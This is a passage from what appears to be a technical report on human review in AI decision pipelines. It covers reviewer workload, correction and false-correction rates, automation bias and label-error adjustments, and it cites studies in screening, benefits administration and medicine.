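Flagging cases where models disagree misses any error that all the models share. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, looked for such errors among AI systems that grade text against written criteria. They compared three language models, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, with Jev, a different kind of model that returns only probabilities over a fixed set of answers. On Jev's 84 most confident errors, 12 from each of seven data sets, the language models gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 96.0% of their verdicts. If the errors had been independent,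 the figure would have been 50.3%.

The result was similar for Perplexity's Decider, a second model of Jev's type. The language models repeated 86.5% of its most confident errors, compared with an expected 47.9%. More expensive models from the same three companies also repeated most of the errors from both Jev and Decider.

Some of these errors are debatable. Where several people had rated each item, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on items the raters disagreed about, so the models may share a defensible reading of those items. But the models also repeated errors on items where the raters were unanimous.

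Low-confidence flags miss these errors too, because Jev made them with high confidence. Rao and Callison-Burch also simulated sending Jev's least confident verdicts to a language model. Even with thresholds chosen on the test data, this beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points. Adding more models to a pipeline may therefore not correct its most confident errors, so people need to check a sample of accepted cases to find them.

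### From flagged cases to reviewer-days

To plan staffing, a manager has to convert the share of cases sent for review into hours of work. In *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026) convert cases into working time for Norway's breast screening programme, where two radiologists read each of about 247,000 examinations in 2024. At one minute per reading, the readings take 1,177 seven-hour days. They assume 180 working days a year rather than the standard 226, to allow for training, breaks and sick leave, so the total is 6.5 person-years.

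Replacing one of the two readers with AI would halve the time spent reading scans, saving 3.3 person-years, or only about 4.5% of the radiologists' total work. Group discussions of suspicious scans took 2.9 person-years and follow-up examinations took 6.2. If the AI raised the share of women called back from 3.2% to 5.5%, the extra examinations would take about 4.6 person-years, more than the time saved on reading.

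Staffing estimates should use the mean time per case, because the total time is the mean multiplied by the number of cases. The median can be far lower. In the Norwegian data, the median reading time was 25 seconds and the mean was 41 seconds, even after Hovda and colleagues excluded readings longer than ten minutes.

Flagged cases also tend to take longer than average. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports reading times from Germany, where software tagged some scans as normal. Radiologists spent a mean of 39 seconds on those scans and 67 seconds on the others. The software tagged 59.4% of scans as normal, but leaving them unread would have saved only about 46% of the reading time. The radiologists could see the tag, which may have made them read the tagged scans faster. *The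 impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists*, a study of 11 radiologists reading chest X-rays over four months, likewise found that reading times rose with the AI's abnormality score.

In the running example, the pipeline flags 2,000 of 10,000 cases. Suppose a reviewer needs four minutes for an average case and six for a flagged one. Another 200 cases arrive that the AI cannot process, perhaps because a file is damaged. A tenth of the flagged cases need a second opinion, which takes 12 minutes of staff time. With a seven-hour day, the work is:

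| Work | Cases | Minutes each | Reviewer-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged cases | 2,000 | 6 | 28.6 |
| Cases the AI cannot process | 200 | 4 | 1.9 |
| Second opinions | 200 | 12 | 5.7 |
| Total | | | 36.2 |

Multiplying 2,000 cases by four minutes would have given 19 days, about half the real figure. Reviewing all 10,200 cases once would take 97 days, so reviewing 20% of them still takes about 37% as much work as reviewing every case once.

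Cases the AI cannot process can add more work than this. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, a UK study, the AI excluded 8.7% of cases, which still needed two human readers. Human readings therefore fell by 46% instead of 50%. Arbitrations rose by 53%.

Reviewers spend most of their time, about 18.6 of the 28.6 days, on the 1,300 flagged answers that were already right. Each error found takes about 17 minutes of review on average, but additional errors take longer to find as the review share grows. Raising the share from 20% to 30% adds 50 minutes of review per additional error, and raising it from 30% to 50% adds 109.

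Published estimates of how much review effort a pipeline saves often rest on assumed review times. Sanlier and colleagues estimate that their models could cut review effort by 59% if people fully reviewed only the items on which fewer than three models agreed and quickly checked those on which exactly three did. They assumed that a quick check takes a fifth as long as a full review, and did not time any reviewers. If a quick check takes half as long as a full review, the saving is 54%.

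### Peaks and backlogs

If the 10,000 cases in the example arrive over 20 working days, they create an average of 760 minutes of work a day, and two reviewers can do 840. But if one day brings twice the usual work, the reviewers end it 680 minutes behind. With only 80 spare minutes a day, they need another eight and a half days to catch up. Alves and colleagues set reviewers' limits for each batch of cases because work that balances over a month may not balance every day. They also warn against training a model to specialise in the cases it will keep, because if reviewers are unavailable, the model must also decide the cases meant for them.

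It is best to choose the number of reviewers and the number of cases to flag together. *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (2024) does this for content moderation, weighing the cost of filtering and hiring against prediction errors and delay. Moderation systems typically assign posts to reviewers at random, which gives each reviewer a separate queue. Some reviewers can then fall behind while others have nothing to do.

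A system can lower its confidence threshold for review when a backlog builds up. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* derives the best rule for a system whose experts are always right. The rule is Chow's rule with the cost of delaying later cases added to the cost of each review. If an error costs 100 and a review costs 20, cases below 80% confidence go to review. Adding a delay cost of 20 lowers the threshold to 60%.

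In the paper's tests on medical exam questions, taking the queue into account lowered costs when experts could not keep up and made no difference otherwise. With a moving threshold, the pipeline accepts more doubtful answers at busy times, so the designer should also project accuracy for the busiest periods.

A system that learns from expert reviews gets feedback only on the cases experts review. If the AI happens to be right on a few reviewed cases at one confidence level, the system could stop flagging cases at that level and never discover that it had overestimated the AI's accuracy. The paper's method guards against this by assuming the lowest accuracy that is plausible given the reviews so far, which sends more cases to experts at first.

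### Time per case and the share of errors found

Reviewers can clear a backlog by working faster, but they may then miss more errors. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search. If finding an error takes κ minutes on average, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

1 − e^(−V/κ).

With κ = 5, a reviewer finds 45% of errors when spending three minutes per case, 70% with six minutes and 91% with twelve. In the running example, reviewers spending six minutes per case would find about 489 of the 700 flagged errors. Final accuracy would then be 94.9% instead of the projected 97%, even if reviewers introduced no errors of their own.

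This changes the choice of review share. The table shows the same 12,000 minutes of review divided among different numbers of cases, again with κ = 5.

| Cases reviewed | Minutes each | AI errors among them | Share found | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 24 | 275 | 99% | 273 |
| 1,000 | 12 | 475 | 91% | 432 |
| 2,000 | 6 | 700 | 70% | 489 |
| 3,000 | 4 | 820 | 55% | 452 |
| 5,000 | 2.4 | 930 | 38% | 355 |

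If experts are assumed to be perfect, reviewing more cases always looks better. But when time is limited, reviewing 5,000 cases quickly finds fewer errors than reviewing 1,000 carefully. The formula suits errors that a patient reader will eventually spot, such as a wrong figure in a report, but not cases that the reviewer lacks the knowledge or information to decide, where extra time may not help.

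Lijo tested the idea on AI reviewers, not people. A Claude model checked short financial briefs, some with one wrong figure planted in them, and could look up a limited number of lines in the companies' accounts. It caught none of the planted errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and 100% with nine, which covered every line. Each rate comes from 25 faulty briefs, and the curve fitted the results only slightly better than a straight line.

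In another test, 30% of the briefs contained an error. When Lijo told the reviewer that the rate was 3%, it made about seven fewer lookups per brief, and 22.5% of the final briefs contained a wrong figure, compared with none when it had the true rate. For every error that got through, the reviewer had not looked at a line that would have exposed it.

The human evidence that Lijo cites is less direct. In one study, consultants worked on a business problem chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Those without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% got the right answer. Those with GPT-4 and some training in using it took 26.2 minutes on average, and 60.0% got the right answer. The consultants were solving a problem with AI, not reviewing flagged cases, and the study did not set how long they spent. We therefore can't use it to estimate how many errors a reviewer would find in a given time.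 A designer can measure that by timing the pipeline's own reviewers on cases with known errors.

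## Replacing the perfect expert with measured correction rates

The *correction rate*, c, is the share of flagged AI errors that the expert corrects. The *false-correction rate*, h, is the share of flagged, correct AI answers that the expert changes to a wrong one. The perfect-expert assumption is the special case in which c is 100% and h is zero. Muric and Minton made this assumption so that reviewer error would not obscure the effect of their thresholds. They call the extension to imperfect reviewers straightforward. The algebra is straightforward, but finding values of c and h that hold for flagged cases is harder.

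### Final accuracy with an imperfect expert

Flagged errors make up a share α × r of all cases, and the expert puts right a fraction c of them. Flagged right answers make up a share α × (1 − r), and the expert spoils a fraction h of those. So

final accuracy = AI accuracy + α × [r × c − (1 − r) × h].

In the running example, the AI is 90% accurate and the system flags 2,000 of 10,000 cases, 700 of them errors. With c = 80% and h = 5%, the experts correct 560 of the 700 errors but change 65 of the 1,300 right answers to wrong ones. The net gain is 495 cases, so final accuracy is 94.95% instead of the 97% projected with perfect experts.

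Subtracting this formula from the perfect-expert projection, AI accuracy + α × r, gives the gap between them:

gap = α × [r × (1 − c) + (1 − r) × h].

The expression in square brackets is the expert's error rate on flagged cases. Here the experts leave 140 errors uncorrected and add 65, so they are wrong on 205 of 2,000 cases, or 10.25%. One fifth of that rate gives the 2.05-point gap. A designer who knows this error rate can calculate final accuracy without separating c from h. But if a new threshold or model changes the mix of right and wrong answers among the flagged cases, the error rate changes too, and the designer needs both c and h to recalculate it.

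The loss can be much larger for a rare class. In the earlier example with 200 positive cases, ranking B flagged 70 of the 80 positives that the AI had missed, for a projected sensitivity of 95%. Suppose it also flagged 60 positives that the AI had found. With c = 80% and h = 5%, the experts recover 56 of the missed positives and wrongly dismiss three that the AI had found. Sensitivity is then 86.5%, a loss of 8.5 points, while overall accuracy falls by only two points. Experts may also correct misses and false alarms at different rates, so a screening service should measure c and h separately for each class.

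### When review lowers accuracy

Review does harm when (1 − r) × h is greater than r × c, because the experts then spoil more answers than they correct. This happens exactly when the expert is less accurate than the AI on the flagged cases. Rearranging the condition gives the lowest flag precision at which review breaks even:

r = h ÷ (c + h).

With c = 80% and h = 5%, this is 5.9%, far below the 35% in the running example.

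Review can lower the accuracy of a pipeline when the AI is very accurate and the reviewers are weaker. Suppose an AI is right on 98% of 10,000 cases, and the system flags 1,000 of them, including 100 errors. The reviewers correct 50 of the errors (c = 50%) but spoil 72 of the 900 right answers (h = 8%). Final accuracy is 97.78%, slightly below the 98% without review, whereas the perfect-expert projection is 99%. The reviewers are right on 87.8% of the flagged cases, while the AI was right on 90% of them. A team that upgrades its model should therefore check whether review still helps, since a better model often leaves fewer errors to find.

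The break-even point also applies to each additional block of reviews. The table recalculates the running example at other review shares.

| Review share | Projected accuracy, perfect expert | Final accuracy, c = 80% and h = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 5% | 92.8% | 92.1% |
| 10% | 94.8% | 93.5% |
| 20% | 97.0% | 95.0% |
| 30% | 98.2% | 95.5% |
| 50% | 99.3% | 95.4% |
| 100% | 100% | 93.5% |

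With these imperfect experts, accuracy stops rising once they review about 30% of cases, because only 5.5% of the next 2,000 cases are errors, just under the break-even rate of 5.9%. Reviewing every case gives no higher accuracy than reviewing a tenth of them. The table keeps c and h constant, but experts probably make fewer correct answers wrong among the easy cases late in the ranking, so actual accuracy may level off rather than fall.

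*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) shows that a reviewer can detect more errors without significantly improving accuracy. In its experiment, one language model answered questions, an AI reviewer accepted or rejected each answer, and the first model revised the rejected answers. When the model reviewed its own work, it detected more errors than any other reviewer, but accuracy did not improve significantly. It also rejected 35% of the correct answers, and only 15% of its rejections led to a useful repair. A reviewer from a different model family detected fewer errors, but 43% of its rejections led to a useful repair, and it produced the only significant gain in accuracy.

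Self-review did little damage only because the first model mostly kept its correct answers when the reviewer rejected them. Of 18 such answers, the model changed three, all to wrong ones, and repeated the other 15, so h was about 6%. If the model had changed all 18 to wrong answers, h would have been 35% and accuracy would have fallen below the level with no review. A designer should therefore calculate c and h from final answers, because the number of errors a reviewer notices is not enough to determine them.

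### Why an expert's average accuracy is the wrong input

A general figure such as "our reviewers are 95% accurate" probably overstates their accuracy on flagged cases. The system selects those cases for being difficult, and what is hard for an AI, such as a blurred scan, is often hard for people too.

*Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) measured human accuracy on the cases where an image classifier had low confidence. Members of the public saw photographs with the classifier's label and confidence score, and judged whether the label was right. The paper then calculated the accuracy of a team in which the AI decided the cases above a confidence threshold and people decided the rest. The classifier, ResNet-50, is long out of date, but the human results are still informative.

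On photographs of everyday objects, the AI alone was 83.1% accurate. Having people decide the cases below the best confidence threshold raised accuracy to 90.4%, with people right on 80.5% of those cases. People found photographs of 200 bird species harder. The AI alone was 85.8% accurate on these, and the team reached 87.7% at best. With the threshold at 85% confidence, the AI kept about three quarters of the bird photographs and was right on 95.5% of them. People were right on only 51.7% of the rest, so the team was 84.8% accurate, one point below the AI alone. Perfect experts would have raised the team's accuracy to 96.6%.

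The participants had been right on 65.5% of all the bird photographs they saw, but using that average for the low-confidence ones would have overstated their accuracy by about 14 points. The main reason is that they accepted 89.9% of the right labels but rejected only 41.2% of the wrong ones, so their accuracy on any set of photographs depends on how often the AI is wrong there. At these rates, they would be right on about 83% of an ordinary mix of the bird photographs. Below the 85% threshold, where the AI is wrong on about 44% of photographs, they would be right on only 68%.

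This calculation also changes the study's result. Nguyen and colleagues chose equal numbers of right and wrong AI answers, so 662 of the 787 judgements below the threshold concerned a wrong label, a much larger share than in the full set of photographs. With the full set's mix of right and wrong answers, the formula gives a team accuracy of about 88.9%, which is higher than the AI's alone. But that figure counts every rejected error as corrected, and the participants never had to name the right bird. If they could name it after fewer than about a third of their correct rejections, review would again make the team less accurate than the AI alone.

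Some of the errors that people accepted show why the AI and its reviewers make the same mistakes. The classifier mistook Forster's terns for common terns and great grey shrikes for loggerhead shrikes, and participants repeatedly agreed with it. These birds look alike, so an amateur has little chance of spotting the mistake.

The choice of flagged cases can affect people's accuracy, even if the individual cases are no harder. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, asked 226 online participants to classify 150 galaxy photographs as smooth or not smooth. One group saw equal numbers of each, another saw 90% smooth galaxies and another saw 10%. The researchers removed unclear images and drew every group's photographs from the same two pools.

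Participants did worse on whichever class was more common. They recognised 79% of smooth galaxies when these were rare, 72% when the classes were balanced and 62% when most galaxies were smooth. Average accuracy was 75% in the balanced group and about 65% in the other two. The overall difference between groups was not statistically significant, but the interaction between group and class was, meaning that recognition of each class depended on the mix participants saw. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people expect a mixture of answers and start to doubt themselves after giving the same one many times in a row. In the unbalanced groups, participants who switched answers after a long run were more likely to be wrong. Studies of visual search, such as baggage screening, have found the opposite problem, with people missing rare targets.

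Either effect matters for a pipeline because flagging often changes the balance of classes. Pesenti and colleagues tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays, where about 3% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. When the methods deferred about a tenth of all cases, they deferred between 38% and 48% of the collapsed lungs. A reviewer tested on an ordinary mix of X-rays would therefore see a much higher share of collapsed lungs in the live pipeline. The researchers suggest warning reviewers that the deferred cases may be unevenly distributed.

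Designers can reduce the problem by testing experts on the distinctions the model makes least reliably. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) does this when choosing among several experts. For each case, the model produces a set of plausible answers, and the method compares the experts' past accuracy on those answers alone. If that set contains two species of tern, an expert's record on gulls is irrelevant. But each expert may have seen few terns, so the method often produces ties between experts.

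The most direct way to measure c and h is to give experts a random sample of flagged cases whose correct answers are known, and count the results separately for cases the AI got right and cases it got wrong. The test should use the live interface, because whether the expert sees the AI's answer can change both rates. The results will be uncertain if the sample contains few AI errors.

### An assumed correction rate in a medical study

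Researchers who drop the perfect-expert assumption often replace it with a guess. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (Ali, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to sort orthopaedic notes in English, Hindi and Punjabi into six categories, such as spinal or hip disorders. Fixed rules flagged a note if the model's confidence was below 60%, if the symptoms did not support the category, or if the text had language problems such as mixed scripts.

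On 5,000 notes, the model alone was 71.5% accurate, making 1,425 errors. The rules accepted 72.3% of its answers, and 84.4% of those were right. That left about 564 errors among the accepted notes and 861 among the 1,385 flagged notes, so 62% of the flagged notes contained errors (the flag precision). Ali and colleagues then assumed that reviewers would correct 70% of the flagged errors, or about 603. They describe this scenario as hypothetical, and no clinician reviewed the notes.

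They do not calculate a final accuracy, but the formula gives one. At the assumed correction rate and with no false corrections, it is 83.6%, which is below the 84.4% selective accuracy and about five points below the 88.7% that perfect correction would give. If reviewers also wrongly changed 10% of the 524 correct answers among the flagged notes, final accuracy would fall to 82.5%.

The AI's own accuracy is a bigger uncertainty here. The study reports that the same model was 87.9% accurate on the full test set but only 71.5% accurate on these 5,000 notes, which the researchers say they selected from that set at random. Chance cannot explain a 16-point gap in a random sample that large. Until someone explains the gap, the projection illustrates the calculation but is a poor guide to the system's accuracy.

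### Sensitivity analysis

When an input is a guess, a designer can repeat the projection with other plausible values and see how much the answer changes. This is called sensitivity analysis (the name has nothing to do with a test's sensitivity). For the running example, the final accuracies are:

| | h = 0% | h = 5% | h = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 60% | 94.20% | 93.55% | 92.90% |
| c = 80% | 95.60% | 94.95% | 94.30% |
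| c = 100% | 97.00% | 96.35% | 95.70% |

A ten-point change in c changes final accuracy by α × r × 10, or 0.7 points. The same change in h changes it by α × (1 − r) × 10, or 1.3 points. The false-correction rate h matters more here because most flagged answers were already right. For the orthopaedic notes, where most flagged answers were wrong, a ten-point change in c changes accuracy by 1.7 points, while the same change in h changes it by only about one. The designer should put most effort into measuring the rate that could change the result most, which depends on these multipliers and on how uncertain each rate is.

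The calculation can also find the correction rate needed to reach a target accuracy. To reach 96% with h at 5%, reviewers would have to correct 95% of the flagged errors. If that seems unrealistic, the pipeline needs a better model or a better ranking.

Changing one rate at a time can mislead because c and h tend to move together. Reviewers who readily overrule the AI will correct more of its errors but also change more of its right answers to wrong ones. With c = 90% and h = 15%, final accuracy is 94.35%, lower than with the more cautious reviewers in the middle of the table.

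### A simulation of food-assistance payments

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) shows how sensitivity analysis works in a more complicated pipeline. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps low-income households in the United States buy food. States run it, and a 2025 law will make them pay part of the benefits if their payment error rate is 6% or more. This rate is the sum of overpayments and underpayments divided by total benefits. The smallest penalty is 5% of a state's benefit spending, and some states could owe over a billion dollars a year.

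One remedy is to have experienced staff check cases before the first payment. The simulation compares three ways of directing their time:

- A statistical model ranks cases by their risk of error, and staff search the riskiest ones.
- An AI reads every case file and flags specific discrepancies, such as a wage that does not match the payslip.
- Staff check all the AI's flags, starting with the riskiest cases, and then search the cases without flags.

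The simulation starts from federal quality-control records rather than an AI's reading of case files. For these records, state auditors re-examined a random sample of cases and recorded each error and its cause. Chohlas-Wood trained the risk model on records from 2022 and 2023 and ran the simulation on those from 2024. He used the cause of each error to classify it as detectable or undetectable. For example, an AI could detect a typing mistake, but not income from a job that the applicant never mentioned. The simulation then flags each detectable error with a probability of 80%, and adds enough false flags that 80% of all flags mark real errors.

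Checking a flag takes five minutes, and if the error is real, staff correct it 80% of the time. Searching one part of a case, such as earned income, without a flag takes ten minutes and has a 50% chance of correcting everything wrong there. A false flag wastes five minutes but never leads staff to change a correct payment, so h is zero.

Of the 48 states and the District of Columbia, 27 started at or above 6%. The combined method brought 26 of them below 6%, while risk scores alone did so for 25 and AI flags alone for 19. Where both the combined method and risk scores alone succeeded, using risk scores alone typically cost about seven times as much. AI flags alone were enough in California, but Massachusetts was still above 6% after staff corrected what the AI could detect.

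Chohlas-Wood then changed the assumptions one at a time. The table gives the number of the 27 jurisdictions that get below 6%.

| Assumption | AI flags only | Combined | Risk scores only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main assumptions | 19 | 26 | 25 |
| Staff correct 60% of flagged errors | 17 | 24 | 25 |
| Staff correct 100% of flagged errors | 21 | 27 | 25 |
| AI flags 60% of detectable errors | 17 | 25 | 25 |
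| AI flags 100% of detectable errors | 21 | 27 | 25 |
| AI can detect fewer types of error | 14 | 25 | 25 |
| AI can detect more types of error | 27 | 27 | 25 |
| Searches without flags succeed 80% of the time | 19 | 27 | 27 |

If staff correct only 60% of flagged errors, the combined method brings fewer jurisdictions below 6% than risk scores alone. It is still cheaper in most places where both methods succeed, but its review costs are generally tiny compared with the penalties, so a state near 6% should care more about getting below it than about saving on review. The correction rate can therefore change which method a state should choose, and assuming perfect correction would have hidden this effect.

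With AI flags alone, the share of detectable errors that staff correct is the detection rate multiplied by the correction rate. This share is 64% under the main assumptions and 48% if either rate falls to 60%. With the combined method, failed corrections are worse than missed flags, because staff search cases without flags and may find errors that the AI missed, but they do not search a flagged case again after checking its flags.

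The types of error the AI can detect matter most when reviewers check only what the AI flags, with results ranging from 14 jurisdictions to all 27. Better reviewers would not close that gap, because they would never see the errors the AI misses.

Flag precision stays fixed at 80% throughout, which makes it fairly safe to ignore false corrections. In the break-even condition, r × c is 0.64 and (1 − r) × h cannot exceed 0.20, so staff would correct more payments than they made wrong even if they acted on every false flag. Each correction takes about eight minutes of checking. If only 20% of flags were real, each would take 31 minutes, and false corrections could matter. No one yet knows the real precision. Chohlas-Wood says that AI's ability to find these errors reliably remains an open question, and warns that incorrect flags could lead to burdensome requests for documents.

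### Errors in the reference standard

Measuring c and h requires a source of right answers, and the reviewer's own answers are the worst choice. If they define the truth, c is 100% and h is zero, however careless the reviewer is. This can happen by accident when a pipeline stores reviewers' decisions as the correct labels and someone later uses those labels to calculate accuracy. The SNAP records avoid the problem because separate auditors interview households again and collect new information, so they know more than the caseworker did.

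The best available standard is often another expert, who may disagree with the reviewer. Researchers sometimes exclude disputed cases, as Pesenti and colleagues did with galaxies on which fewer than 60% of the original volunteers agreed. Excluding them suits an experiment on class balance, but a pipeline flags disputed cases in particular, so leaving them out would make c look too high.

If the error rates of the labels are known, a simple formula corrects for them. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, set it out for people who mark AI answers as right or wrong. Let s be the share of truly right answers that they mark right, and f the share of truly wrong answers that they mark right. If the true accuracy is A, the share they mark right is

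observed accuracy = s × A + f × (1 − A),

and solving for A gives

A = (observed accuracy − f) ÷ (s − f).

Suppose the pipeline's true final accuracy is 95%, and the checkers mark 97% of right answers and 20% of wrong answers as right. The observed accuracy is 93.15%, almost two points too low. The checkers are much worse at judging wrong answers, but right answers are so common that rejecting 3% of them has the larger effect. The formula gives (0.9315 − 0.20) ÷ 0.77 = 0.95, which is the true accuracy.

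Epidemiologists have used this correction since the 1970s to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies it to a language model that judged whether two reviews of a scientific paper made the same criticism. The model correctly labelled 87.1% of matching pairs and 96.8% of non-matching ones. At those rates, if it labels 5% of pairs as matches, the true figure is about 2%, because most of those labels are false alarms. If it labels 20% as matches, the true figure is also about 20%. Label errors can therefore badly distort the estimate for a rare category while barely affecting the estimate for a common one.

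When the labels are used to measure an expert, the correction also assumes that, given the true answer, a mistake in the label does not make a mistake by the expert more likely. Choi and colleagues state this independence assumption for a language model checked against human labels, and it applies equally to a human reviewer. For example, if a reviewer is right 85% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the reference labels are right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, the two agree on 81.5% of cases. With s at 95% and f at 5%, the formula gives (0.815 − 0.05) ÷ 0.90 = 0.85, which is the reviewer's true accuracy.

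If every wrong label is on a case the reviewer also gets wrong, the reviewer agrees with the labels on 90% of cases, which overstates the reviewer's true accuracy of 85%. The correction then raises the estimate further, to 94.4%. Such shared errors are most likely on flagged cases, because an ambiguous scan can mislead the reviewer and the person who labelled it in the same way. Adding more experts with the same training may not help. A standard based on different information, such as a biopsy or a later diagnosis, is safer.

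Choi and colleagues point out that if the labels' error rates are unknown, a single label per case cannot determine the true accuracy without further assumptions. An observed 93.15% could mean an accuracy of 95% with the imperfect checkers above, or 93.15% with perfect ones. To distinguish these, the team needs repeated labels or a sample of cases that more reliable experts have settled.

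## How reviewers behave when an AI has handled the case first

Designers often measure c and h by giving experts a set of cases with no AI involved. Those rates may not hold in the live pipeline, because an AI's answer gives reviewers something to agree with or argue against, and even a bare flag tells them that a machine found the case difficult. The effect depends on what the reviewer knows:

- If the reviewer sees the AI's answer, automation bias can lower c, and distrust of the AI can raise h.
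- If the reviewer learns only that the AI abstained, there is no answer to follow, but the reviewer may still read something into the abstention.
- If the reviewer does not know about the AI, rates measured without it should carry over, provided that the test cases were as hard as the flagged ones and had the same mix of classes.

DWP's checks on early benefit payments come close to this last situation.

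### Clinicians who knew that the AI had abstained

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) tested whether clinicians make the same decisions as they would alone when an AI tells them it is abstaining. The study recruited 259 clinicians who treat hospital patients in nine US states. Each read nine written cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure. A patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of these, or none. Each condition has its own standard treatment, so every case called for three yes-or-no decisions.

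The first three cases involved no AI. For the other six, a model gave each condition a score from 0 to 100. Of the clinicians, 125 chosen at random saw every score, while the other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of any score likely to mislead them. Before continuing, the second group had to confirm that a deferral did not indicate whether the model rated the condition as likely.

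The researchers used the known diagnoses to choose 28 of the 135 predictions and withheld the scores for those. The model was right on only about 10% of the 28, so flag precision was about 90%, compared with 35% in the running example. The results below cover decisions about these 28 predictions.

| | No AI | Misleading scores shown | Misleading scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment accuracy | 62% | 50%* | 55% |
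| Unnecessary treatment, as a share of decisions where none was needed | 40% | 55%* | 41% |
| Missed treatment, as a share of decisions where it was needed | 31% | 41%* | 42%* |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the cases with no AI.

Clinicians' accuracy fell by 12 points when they saw misleading scores, an example of automation bias. Withholding the scores returned unnecessary treatment to its usual level, but clinicians still missed 42% of the treatments that patients needed. Their sensitivity was therefore 58%, whereas a designer who had measured these clinicians without AI would have projected 69%.

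The evidence on overall accuracy is weaker. Accuracy was 62% without AI and 55% when the AI abstained, but the difference was not significant and the confidence intervals are wide (47% to 75% and 40% to 69%). Accuracy under abstention might therefore be the same as without AI or much worse. Jabbour and colleagues compared each AI condition only with the no-AI cases, so they did not test whether 55% was significantly better than 50%.

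One suggested explanation for the missed treatments is that clinicians took an abstention to mean the condition was absent, even though their understanding had been checked. Another is that conditions with visible scores came to mind more easily than those without. The second could happen only because the AI showed some of a patient's scores and hid others. An earlier experiment on wildlife conservation, in which the AI showed either everything or nothing, found that abstention reduced the harm from wrong predictions. A pipeline that hands whole cases to reviewers may therefore avoid part of the problem.

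Experience with similar tools may also help. When the AI abstained, missed treatments rose from 30% to 43% among clinicians who had never used AI in their practice, but only from 35% to 37% among those who had. This comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group was older and included a larger share of physicians, so experience may not explain the difference.

The study used written cases in an online survey that took about 20 minutes. No patient was at risk, and clinicians under pressure on a real ward might rely on the AI more or less than they did here. The cases without AI always came first, so practice or tiredness could account for some of the difference. The clinicians also had little training in what an abstention meant. The 11-point rise in missed treatments is good evidence that reviewers' unaided error rates can change when an AI has handled the case first, but the size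 of the rise can't be assumed to apply to other pipelines.

### Accepting the AI's errors

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) is a study of reviewers who always see the AI's answer. The researchers asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. Each participant saw ten tables, each with one suggested figure, and marked the figure correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, so they controlled where the errors were. They scored the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong suggestion.

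Half of the participants had to type in the right figure whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong. They let more errors through than the other participants, as one would expect if people avoid extra work, but they also rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, though the difference disappeared in a regression that controlled for participants' characteristics. Requiring a correction lowered both c and h, so its effect on a pipeline depends on flag precision. When most flagged answers are already right, as in the running example, the lower h could help accuracy more than the lower c hurts it.

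The type of error made a much bigger difference. Participants caught 82% of suggestions with a mistyped digit and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that they had to understand the reporting rules to recognise. One correct suggestion looked wrong to anyone who did not know the rules, and 79% of participants rejected it. A correction rate measured on typing mistakes would be much too high for a pipeline whose model misapplies rules.

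Participants who were more sceptical of AI missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct suggestions. Beck and colleagues had surveyed 1,230 of the participants a week earlier about their attitudes to AI and automation. More than half of the scored suggestions were wrong, which favoured the sceptics. If only a tenth had been wrong, the same habit of rejecting suggestions might have lowered their accuracy.

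Experts also miss many errors. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 people with teaching experience rated 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing, using a five-point scale. They first rated every video on their own, then saw an AI's scores and reasons, said how far they agreed with each one, and could change their own ratings. The researchers had altered some of the AI's scores by at least two points, and 26 of these planted errors were clear enough to use in the analysis.

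The experts disagreed with the AI on 44% of the planted errors and on 10% of the scores where the AI was right. They noticed 55% of errors of four points but only 29% of errors of two points. They were better at spotting undeserved praise (51%) than undeserved criticism (40%).

Experts rarely changed their ratings after noticing an error by the AI. They revised 21% of their ratings where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was right. The low rate for planted errors is less of a concern because the experts had given their own ratings before they saw the AI's. An expert who recognised a planted error had no reason to change a sound rating, and missing the error did no harm unless the expert then moved towards it, which can have happened in at most 21% of these ratings. But the experts also kept most of their ratings when the AI was right, so they gave up much of the help it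 could have offered.

In one video on cell division, the narrator placed DNA replication in the wrong phase. All 12 experts had accepted the explanation, but the AI pointed out the error.

### Reviewers who overrule the AI or benefit from it

Reviewers do not always show automation bias. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) had four radiologists act as second readers of mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The first reader was a commercial AI for a random half of the cases and one of five other radiologists for the rest. The second readers saw the first reader's marks as identical boxes on the image and could keep them, delete them or add their own. For a random half of the cases, chosen separately, they were also told whether the first reader was the AI or a colleague.

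Across all the readings, counted separately for each breast, second readers corrected 213 of 446 errors by first readers, which gives a c of about 48%. They changed 68 of 1,314 correct opinions to wrong ones, for an h of about 5%. They deleted 49% of false alarms but found only 38% of missed cancers. (These figures come from the paper's table of outcomes, which implies slightly less agreement between readers than the text reports.)

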